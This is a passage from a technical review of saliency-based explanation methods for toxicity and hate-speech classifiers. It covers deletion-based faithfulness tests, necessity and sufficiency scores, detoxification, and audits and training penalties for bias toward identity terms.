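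A similar test removes tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports the average share of tokens that had to be removed. On short film-review sentences, a BERT classifier changed its label after losing 64 per cent of the tokens in the order given by gradient × input, 51 per cent with integrated gradients, and 29 per cent when the order came from deleting each word separately. For an LSTM, the figures were 24, 20 and 25 per cent. Gradient × input did badly on BERT and well on the LSTM, as it did with planted words.

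### The random control

Deleting words at random can also lower a toxicity score. Randomly deleting two of the five words in "Go home, you pathetic liar" has a 70 per cent chance of removing "pathetic", "liar" or both. Deleting the words that a saliency method highlights therefore has to lower the score more than deleting the same number of words at random.

For this reason, *ERASER* also reports results for random importance scores. On film reviews, the gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.142, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency, where lower is better, of 0.112, compared with 0.330, so it clearly carried information about that model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the gradient beat random scores on comprehensiveness (0.024 against 0.000) but did worse on sufficiency (0.031 against 0.005), although 0.031 would look excellent without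 the comparison.

The control can't fix the test if the classifier has learned nothing. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined models that had failed to learn their task, where the plain gradient strongly favoured certain words or positions regardless of content. Removing words didn't change the output, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency were 0.00 for the gradient and for other methods, and neither measure revealed the gradient's bias.

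### Results on misogyny and hate speech

The most detailed deletion results for gradients on abusive language come from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained BERT classifiers on English and Italian tweets, deleted each token separately, and compared the change in probability with the scores from several saliency methods, including Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which scores words by hiding them.

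The English classifier labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous, with a probability of 0.53. Replacing "Ann" with "David" lowered the probability to 0.14.

| | Ann | is | in | the | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability when deleted | −0.404 | +0.154 | +0.127 | −0.126 | −0.243 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
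| SHAP | 0.27 | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| SOC | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Integrated gradients gives every word the wrong sign. It scores "Ann" and "kitchen" as making the sentence less misogynous, although deleting either lowers the predicted probability of misogyny. In "You are a smart woman", which the classifier also labelled misogynous, deleting "woman" lowered the probability by 0.476, but integrated gradients gave the word a negative score.

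The baseline input may be responsible. In both sentences, the words' scores add up to a negative number. The method is complete, meaning that all the scores sum to the classifier's output for the sentence minus its output for the baseline. The classifier must therefore have rated the baseline as more misogynous than the sentence, unless the markers at the start and end of the text had positive scores large enough to offset the words' negative total.

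Attanasio and colleagues concluded that SHAP and SOC were faithful and gradient methods were not, but in six of the seven texts they print, the token with the highest plain gradient score was also the one whose deletion changed the probability most. This fits the results with planted words, where the gradient norm was the best method for BERT. The plain gradient's weakness is that its scores have no sign and are often close together. In "You are a smart woman", it gave "woman" 0.27 and "smart" 0.25, although deleting "smart" changed the probability by less than 0.01.

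One of the Italian texts shows how deleting single words can mislead. It begins with a two-word oath that is coarse but not misogynous, then makes a misogynous remark. The classifier gave the text a 0.03 probability of being misogynous. Deleting either word of the oath raised the probability above 0.8, so the two words together must have kept it low. SHAP gave one of them a score of −0.69 and the other −0.01, which hides the second word's effect.

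Seven texts are too few to rank methods, and other small comparisons give different results. *ferret* (2022), a software package for comparing explanations, found that SHAP and the gradient had the best average comprehensiveness and sufficiency on ten HateXplain posts labelled as hate speech. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* measured the fall in confidence after removing highlighted tokens, and found that the faithfulness of gradient methods carried over between languages better than that of other methods. *ToxiTrace* runs a similar masking test, but on classifiers trained to have better gradients.

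Larger studies of other kinds of text also disagree. Atanasova and colleagues compared methods on three tasks and three types of network in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). They judged gradient methods best overall and found deleting words one at a time, LIME, and a sampled version of SHAP considerably less faithful. Later work that changed how the models were trained reached the opposite conclusion.

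### The objection that the edited text is unnatural

Deleting "the" from "Ann is in the kitchen" lowers the probability of a misogyny label from 0.53 to about 0.40, which changes the label at a threshold of 0.5. The word "the" is unlikely to have been a reason for that label. The drop may instead have occurred because "Ann is in kitchen" is an odd sentence, unlike most of the classifier's training data. Larger deletions leave even stranger fragments.

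Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the clearest version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues. In 2019, Hooker's team argued that when a model does worse on a text with missing words, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this argument needs strengthening. For a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the fall in performance, but people may misinterpret what that fall means.

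People expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the classifier's output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier trained only on single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose that two training runs both give "idiot" a toxicity probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.10 and the other 0.90. The word's importance is then 0.85 in one run and 0.05 in the other, even though the two classifiers might agree on every real word.

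The way of removing words affects how unfamiliar the result is. Hase and colleagues took this to be reflected in how much accuracy dropped when they removed random tokens from two datasets, and they compared five techniques:

- replacing tokens with mask tokens;
- hiding tokens from the attention mechanism, so that no other position draws on them;
- cutting tokens out and closing the gap;
- setting their embeddings to zero;
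- averaging the predictions over likely replacements from a language model.

Mask tokens and hidden tokens lowered accuracy the least. On short film-review sentences, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did, which is another reason to doubt zero as a baseline for integrated gradients. Likely replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best technique. A fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, and the classifier should then change its answer, so this result doesn't prove that likely replacements are less natural.

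The objection matters less when the goal is to learn how the classifier scores the edited comment. If a commenter deletes an insult and resubmits the comment, the site will use the score for the new version, however odd the wording. The objection applies when someone uses the drop in score to measure what the classifier relied on in the original.

### Classifiers that have seen masked text

One response is to train the classifier on masked text as well. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. These classifiers lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets, and their accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points.

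Hase and colleagues also searched for good highlights on BoolQ by trying many random sets of words and keeping the best. The average comprehensiveness of these highlights was 55.8 percentage points with ordinary training and 31.6 with the new training. Much of the highlights' apparent quality under ordinary training probably came from how easily unfamiliar text can push an ordinary classifier to an extreme output.

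Integrated gradients did poorly with both kinds of training. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 16.8 with ordinary training and 12.2 with the new training, while LIME scored 52.0 and 36.3. The new training did improve the sufficiency of integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main results. LIME and the random search have an advantage in such comparisons because they choose words by removing them, as the test does.

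Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this reply further. During training they left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at random, at rates anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. They then tested a saliency method in four steps:

1. Mask the highest-ranked tokens, for example the top 10 per cent.
2. Check statistically whether the network's internal activations still look like those for familiar text.
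3. Recalculate the importance of the remaining tokens, because a word may matter more once another is gone, as with the two insults earlier.
4. Repeat until no words are left, and compare the model's performance at each stage with its performance under random masking.

A method counts as faithful only if masking the words it highlights lowers performance more than masking random words does. Across 16 datasets, methods that score words by masking them were generally more faithful than gradient methods, although the training also made some gradient methods more faithful. Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary classifiers. One reason may be that masking a word gives an ordinary classifier an unfamiliar input, which distorts any importance score based on masking.

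Masked training answers the objection only for classifiers trained that way. A site would have to deploy the retrained classifier, because tests on a retrained copy would not show how the one already in use behaves. Removing tokens only partly takes less work. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which mask part of each token's embedding in proportion to its saliency score. However, a partly masked embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so it may also be unfamiliar to the classifier.

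*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of an edit to within a stated error (agreement), and the model must have been trained on edits of that kind (validity). In the paper's analysis, gradients fail on agreement because the effect of a tiny change to an embedding need not predict the effect of removing a word. Ordinary deletion tests fail on validity. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked text during its initial training, so masking a word is an edit it was trained on.

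This standard, which would rule out most deletion results for toxicity classifiers as evidence of faithfulness, seems too strict for small edits. A training set of millions of comments contains plenty of sentences with a missing "the", and many comments remain ordinary English after losing an insult. The standard is more persuasive for sufficiency tests, which often require the classifier to score two or three isolated words.

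### Necessity and sufficiency in "I hate women"

The other main reply is to replace words with fluent text. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) did this for hate speech in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* and gave each word two scores instead of one.

Their example is "I hate women". The word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful. They define the two scores over texts similar to the original:

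- **Necessity** is the probability that replacing the word changes a hateful prediction to a non-hateful one.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that putting the word into a text without it changes a non-hateful prediction to a hateful one.

The software estimates the necessity and sufficiency scores by masking random sets of words and having a language model fill the gaps. For necessity, the masked set always includes "women", and the resulting sentences include "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying". For sufficiency, "women" always stays and other words change. The classifier then labels about 100 new sentences for each word and each score.

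The necessity score gives a sentence with k replaced words a weight of 1/k, because sentences with fewer changes give more information about a single word. Suppose the original sentence is "I hate women", and a classifier labels the variants "I hate surprises" non-hateful, "I hate crying" hateful, and "I like coffee" non-hateful. The first two variants replace one word and the third replaces two, so the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. The estimated necessity of "women" is the weighted share of variants labeled non-hateful, which is (1 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

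Sufficiency works the opposite way. The software weights each prediction by 1 divided by the number of original words that remain, so a sentence that keeps only "women" counts most. It then subtracts a baseline prediction from the weighted average.

The language model was GPT-2, an older text generator from OpenAI, fine-tuned on about 130,000 comments labelled as harmless. Using only harmless comments matters because a model trained on all comments might complete a sentence about women with more abuse. The classifier would then be right to call the sentence hateful, and "women" would seem sufficient for that label when the new abuse was the real cause.

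Balkır and colleagues tested six BERT classifiers, two for each of three datasets, which they name after the datasets' creators. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general. The researchers calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims from HateCheck, a set of handwritten tests for hate speech classifiers. The table compares these scores with how often each classifier wrongly flagged HateCheck's neutral or positive sentences about the same group, such as "I love [group]".

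| Classifier | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: wrongly flagged | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
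| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

Where sufficiency was high for a group, the classifier usually also flagged harmless mentions of that group. Necessity doesn't reveal this problem. The Founta hate classifier had similar necessity scores for "women" and "Muslims", but it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless sentences about women and 78 per cent of those about Muslims.

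Low necessity was a sign that a classifier also flagged abuse that was not hate speech. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups. It flagged 72 per cent of abusive sentences about individuals, such as "You make me sick", and 37 per cent of those about objects, such as cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged almost none of either. HateCheck counts all these flags as errors because the sentences are not hate speech, but a classifier trained to detect abuse is arguably right to flag an insult to an individual.

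### Why one score cannot carry both

Balkır and colleagues also calculated average SHAP and LIME scores for the same words. SHAP gave "Muslims" similar scores for two abuse classifiers, 0.39 for Founta and 0.37 for Davidson. But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 for the Founta classifier and 0.41 for the Davidson classifier, and they wrongly flagged 78 and 22 per cent of harmless sentences about Muslims, respectively. LIME gave "Muslims" an average score just below zero for the Davidson hate classifier, although that classifier also wrongly flagged 78 per cent of these sentences.

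They did not test gradient methods, but two invented classifiers show that integrated gradients has the same problem. Let h stand for "hate" and w for "women", with each equal to 0 at the baseline and 1 in the sentence. One classifier reacts only when both words are present, and the other reacts to either word:

both required: output = h × w

either enough: output = h + w − h × w

Suppose one classifier flags a comment only if it contains both "hate" and "women", and a second flags any comment containing either word. Both output 1 for "I hate women". Each word is necessary but not sufficient in the first classifier, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 in both classifiers, so a developer can't tell from the map whether the classifier would flag a harmless sentence about women. Gradient × input gives each word 1 in the first classifier and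 0 in the second. It would therefore show "women" as irrelevant in the classifier that flags every mention of women.

### Fluent replacements are not neutral

The fillings varied in quality and got worse as the number of gaps grew. Some changed more than the intended word. For a template calling a group "the dumbest people", one filling was "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which negates the claim as well as changing the group.

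Balkır and colleagues also repeated the experiment with mask tokens in the same places. In all twelve cases, sufficiency stayed within 0.01 of its original value, but necessity was lower. For "women" in the Founta abuse classifier, necessity fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The masks therefore changed fewer predictions than fluent text did, although they should have changed more if their unfamiliarity had been enough to make the classifier drop its hateful label.

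A likely explanation is that the fluent replacements came from a model trained on harmless comments. Replacing the group to produce "I hate surprises" also adds evidence that the sentence is harmless, while a mask token only hides the group. Necessity measured with fluent text therefore combines two effects. The overall pattern across the classifiers was still similar with both methods, and Balkır and colleagues suggest using masks when speed matters or when choosing which comments to examine with full replacements.

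### Rewriting toxic comments

Highlighted words can guide detoxification, which means rewriting a text to remove its toxicity while keeping the rest of its meaning. If a saliency method finds the words that matter, changing a few of them should be enough to remove the toxicity. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, using integrated gradients, attention weights and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the classifier's outputs.

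Their system ranks the words of a toxic text by importance to a toxicity classifier. It masks the important ones in turn, uses a language model to generate replacements, and searches for a version that the classifier labels non-toxic and that stays close to the original meaning. A different toxicity classifier then evaluates the result. The table shows the percentage of rewritten texts that the evaluating classifier labeled non-toxic, for each of two classifiers used to guide the rewriting. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

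| Dataset and guiding classifier | Attention | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, BERT | 81.6 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| DynaHate, DistilBERT | 79.0 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| Microaggressions, BERT | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Microaggressions, DistilBERT | 89.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Social Bias Frames, BERT | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Social Bias Frames, DistilBERT | 82.4 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP each did best in three of the six comparisons, never differing by more than 1.1 percentage points, and attention came last in all six. Integrated gradients always left slightly more of the wording unchanged than KernelSHAP, and Bhan and colleagues conclude from this that it located toxicity most accurately. Using attention kept the text closest to its original meaning, perhaps partly because it removed less of the toxicity.

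These results are better for integrated gradients than those on misogyny, but the test is easier to pass. The system can try several words and replacements, so a poor ranking may only make the search longer. Bhan and colleagues did not include a version that chose words at random, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the saliency scores. Using a second classifier helps check that the rewriting did more than exploit a quirk of the guiding classifier, but it also means the percentages don't directly measure whether the highlighted words controlled the guiding classifier's score.

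CondBERT, an earlier system that chooses words using the weights of a simple linear classifier, removed toxicity more often than the saliency-based system on all three datasets. On DynaHate, 92.3 per cent of its rewritten texts passed as non-toxic, but their similarity to the original meaning was only 69 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for the other system's.

The saliency-based system sometimes changed words unnecessarily. In one example, it replaced a swear word with "hell" and also changed "you" to "they". Bhan and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to the rewritten text, with the original as the baseline input, to score how much each replacement had contributed to the lower toxicity. Repeating the search using these scores increased the share of unchanged wording on DynaHate by nearly 5 per cent.

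## Using saliency to find bias towards identity terms

Five of the six classifiers that Balkır and colleagues tested wrongly flagged at least 78 per cent of harmless sentences about Muslims. Saliency maps may help developers find this kind of fault before users do, because they can show that an identity term, a word that names a social group, is raising the toxicity score.

### How identity terms become signs of toxicity

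Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data. Their classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About 9.6 per cent of their test comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, roughly 58 per cent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a classifier that treated every such comment as toxic would be right more often than wrong.

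The network could in principle have used the surrounding words to tell insults from descriptions, but its training data contained too few harmless examples for it to learn the difference. Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They tested the resulting model on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I hate all [group]" and "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". False positive rates varied 29 per cent less between terms, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the variation. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

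Whether such a bias is unfair depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site removes high-scoring comments, its readers will find it harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with "gay" may appear sooner than others.

This bias has persisted. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black". In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labelled 385 toxic. The auditors had no access to gradients, so they swapped group names and used SHAP, which took two weeks of continuous requests for two of the services. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*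 (2026) still describes the association between identity terms and toxicity as common, and includes anti-racist comments among those that classifiers wrongly penalise.

### What an auditor can learn from an odd highlight

When "gay" is highlighted in "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people", an auditor, someone who checks a classifier for faults, can replace the word with the name of another group and see whether the score falls. A reader may see the highlight as a malfunction, as with the comment about the mayor.

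Even a faithful highlight on an identity term doesn't prove bias. A hate speech classifier should respond to "women" in "I hate women", where the word is necessary but not sufficient for the label. The auditor also needs to know how the classifier treats the same comment about other groups, and whether the pattern extends beyond a few comments.

Ebert and colleagues looked for such patterns by aggregating saliency over a dataset. They computed gradient norms for each comment, kept the five highest-scoring tokens, and recorded their scores in a list with one entry per token in BERT's vocabulary. Software could then group comments whose important words were similar. Among 487 test comments that mention "gay", they found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also had high saliency. The classifier had apparently learned that these discussions are usually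 harmless, so a developer who wants to add harmless comments about gay people to the training data should look for other contexts.

Ebert and colleagues also averaged the scores over all toxic training comments and listed the ten tokens with the highest averages. Inserting one of these tokens at a random place in a harmless comment raised the probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Tokens chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and 13 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' work raised it by only 0.06.

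The low figure for identity terms doesn't rule out bias. Dixon and colleagues had found that "atheist" was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, and terms like that can lower the average enough to hide a strong effect of "gay". A large effect isn't necessarily a fault either, because a real insult should raise the score. Aggregated saliency identifies the words that affect a classifier's score, but a person still has to decide which of those effects are mistakes.

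### Measuring unfairness by swapping groups

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether saliency on identity terms can identify biased predictions. They used Civil Comments and a dataset from a 2019 Jigsaw competition, and selected comments that mention black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They excluded comments with slurs against these groups, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

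The researchers used two types of classifier. BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which process a whole comment and output a score, and they were trained on labelled examples. Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3 are decoder models, which generate text, and the researchers prompted them to classify comments as toxic or not.

For each comment, they calculated individual unfairness, which measures how much the prediction depends on the group named:

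individual unfairness = | p(original) − average of p(versions naming each other group) |

Here p is the probability of the label the classifier gave the original comment. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic. If the probability is 0.50 when the comment names Christians instead and 0.60 when it names Jews, their average is 0.55 and the individual unfairness is 0.25. The formula can miss some bias when there are more than two groups, because differences in opposite directions cancel. With probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 for the other two groups, the individual unfairness would be 0.

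The researchers then took the saliency score of the identity term in each comment, using the one with the largest absolute value if there were several. They measured how these scores correlated with individual unfairness, calculating the correlation separately for each group and predicted label and then averaging the absolute values. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

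### Which methods tracked biased predictions

Wang and colleagues compared 16 variants of saliency and related methods. Many variants differ only in how they reduce a token's list of numbers to one score. The table shows results for race on Civil Comments, with comprehensiveness in percentage points in the last column. Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures the change in output. DecompX traces each token's contribution through the network's layers.

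| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Gradient norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients, usual signed form | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
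| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Occlusion and the gradient norm did well across models and types of bias, while averaging the gradient's components removed nearly all of the signal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging's need to get the sign of each word's effect right. Individual unfairness has no sign, so a method can do well by measuring only the size of the effect.

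The correlations are useful but far from perfect. At a correlation of 0.50, a straight-line relationship with the gradient norm accounts for a quarter of the variation in unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, the best methods account for about a tenth of it.

Comprehensiveness was a poor guide to which method would detect bias. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling correlation with unfairness. Ignoring the sign of the occlusion scores cut comprehensiveness from 13.2 to 0.8 points but slightly improved the correlation. Comprehensiveness probably fell because, without the sign, words that lower the predicted label's probability also rank highly, and deleting them raises that probability. The scores for identity terms still contain the information an auditor needs. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of deleting words from anywhere in a comment, whereas this audit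 measures the effect of replacing one group's name with another's.

An auditor could swap the groups directly instead of using saliency, which takes only one or two extra runs of the classifier per comment. But some words, such as "mosque" in a comment about planning permission, have no obvious counterpart, and a saliency score doesn't need one. Wang and colleagues also found that, for gender bias, the saliency of a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", worked almost as well as that of 222 words for each gender. The gradient norm is also fast, taking about 0.24 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.2 seconds for occlusion.

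### Choosing the fairest model

Saliency was much less useful for comparing models. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model, most of them altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by their average saliency on identity terms over a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then checked whether the ranking matched individual unfairness on separate test comments.

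No saliency method consistently matched measuring individual unfairness on the validation set, which ranked the decoder models perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing a model also changes its saliency scores, so the scores are not comparable between models. A score of 0.2 for "Muslim" may be high in one classifier and low in another. Since swapping groups also usually takes less computation, developers have little reason to choose a model by its saliency.

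### Language models and people as auditors

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find bias in 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. In one version of the test, the models judged whether stereotypes had influenced each prediction. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own predictions, and these were less biased on average than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, which were somewhat more biased than the others, but its answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with individual unfairness.

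In the other version, the judge listed the five or ten words that most influenced the prediction, and the researchers checked whether an identity term was among them. The correlations were between 0.06 and 0.10. A simple rule that flagged the half of predictions with the highest gradient norms on identity terms reached 0.19. The flagged predictions had an average individual unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the others.

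The gradient-norm rule uses the model's gradients directly, whereas a language model has to guess or report what influenced the answer. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than these two judges and might do better.

People detected bias better with some saliency methods than with others. Six annotators examined 48 correct predictions about comments mentioning race. They saw highlights from either three methods with signed scores or three with unsigned scores, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for unsigned occlusion, 0.40 for attention, 0.34 for ordinary occlusion and −0.08 for gradient × input.

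Annotators found the norm form of gradient × input the easiest to interpret, but their bias ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12. The study is small. It also didn't have anyone rate bias without highlights, so it doesn't show how much the highlights helped people beyond what they could guess from the comment alone.

### Penalising saliency during training

If saliency can expose a classifier's reliance on an identity term, training can penalise that reliance. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) gave an early example in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab and tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained identity terms and, they assumed, no hate speech. The classifier flagged 22 per cent of the articles.

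They used SOC, one of the methods in the misogyny tests, which averages the effect of hiding a word while a language model varies the words around it. Their training objective adds the squared SOC scores of 25 identity terms to the usual classification error:

total loss = classification error + α × (sum of squared SOC scores of identity terms)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Because SOC averages over different surroundings, the penalty mainly targets the effect a word has regardless of context, and the classifier can still learn that some combinations of words are hateful. The table compares this method with deleting the identity terms from all texts.

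| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Share of hateful posts found | News articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms on news as much as deletion did, without making classifiers miss more hateful posts. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, confirmed only part of this. With the weaker penalty, the share of news articles their classifiers correctly passed rose from 70.5 to 74.6 per cent. But for classifiers trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, it fell slightly, from 91.9 to 90.9 per cent, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent.

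Wang and colleagues extended the idea to gradient methods. They penalised the saliency of identity terms and chose the penalty strength that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. This consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier missed. It also reduced individual unfairness for race and gender, usually with little loss of accuracy. Attention and the norm form of gradient × input gave the best overall balance.

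Penalising integrated gradients in BERT reduced the gap in missed toxic comments between those about black people and those about white people from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 per cent. But the gap in false positives grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to minimise it. The false-positive gap matters more to a site worried about removing harmless comments about black people. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that training on human rationales can involve a similar trade-off.

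Methods that don't use saliency also had mixed effects. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped cut its average individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but widened the gap in missed toxic comments from 10 to 18 points. Combining these copies with one of the saliency penalties reduced individual unfairness to 0.001 points. Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for the combined methods, which isn't enough to show that the classifiers work well. A classifier that ignored "women" and "men" would score 0 for gender, but it could not tell "I hate women" from a harmless sentence like "I hate oranges".

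### Whether the penalty hides the bias

A classifier trained to have low saliency on identity terms may still be biased. Suppose it gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.7 when the comment mentions black people and 0.4 when it mentions white people, but its output is flat around the embeddings of "black" and "white". The gradient at each word is zero, so a penalty on the gradient norm is also zero and does not reduce the 0.3 difference between the scores.

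The classifier might also switch to relying on associated words, such as first names or neighbourhoods, which swapping only the identity terms would not expose. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues and by Pruthi and colleagues showing that developers can train models to hide their use of sensitive features from explanations.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well explanation scores correlated with individual unfairness in BERT classifiers they had trained with saliency penalties to reduce racial bias. The gradient norm, the norm form of gradient × input, and occlusion still tracked biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients became less reliable after training with gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the method used in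 the developer's penalty, or a closely related one.

This is only partly reassuring, because the test covered one type of model and one type of bias, and the researchers were not trying to deceive anyone. A correlation also shows only that, within one classifier, more biased predictions have higher saliency than less biased ones. If the penalty lowers all the scores, an auditor who looks at their size may still conclude that the bias is gone. Wang and colleagues think this may explain why Dimanov and colleagues, who looked only at the size of the scores, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2020. Swapping groups after training can detect the flat-output problem directly, but finding associated words requires a wider search.

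### Explanation quality for different groups

An audit that compares saliency between groups could also give misleading results if the explanations are better for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues compared explanations for texts about men and women. They tested six explanation methods on five language models, using seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability. The tasks were identifying the gender in a sentence, detecting stereotypes and predicting reoffending, so none of the data concerned toxicity.

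Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, explanation method, measure and training run, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant difference between genders. In 54.8 per cent, the difference also exceeded a common threshold for a small effect. Differences of at least that size appeared in 49 per cent of the combinations that used integrated gradients, the lowest rate of any method, and in 59 per cent of those that used SHAP. Differences remained common when the researchers trained models from scratch on GECOBench's balanced pairs of male and female sentences. They concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gap.

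The result on balanced data has another possible explanation. The task was to identify gender, so "male" and "female" were also the labels. A classifier could learn to look for words such as "she" and label everything else male. Deleting "she" would then change its answer but deleting "he" would not, so comprehensiveness would differ between the genders even if the saliency method treated both alike. The gaps were less frequent, but still present, in the other tasks, where gender was not the label.

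For hate speech, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* reports that fairness-aware training brought highlights from integrated gradients and SHAP closer to the words annotators had marked. This makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. The trained model was also 8.9 percentage points more accurate than BERT.

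## Training classifiers to concentrate their gradients on toxic words

Training can lower the saliency of identity terms, and it can also raise the saliency of words that people consider toxic. For this, developers add a second term to the loss, the number that training tries to minimise:

total loss = classification error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is high when a saliency map gives too little weight to the marked words or too much to the others, and λ sets how much this error counts.

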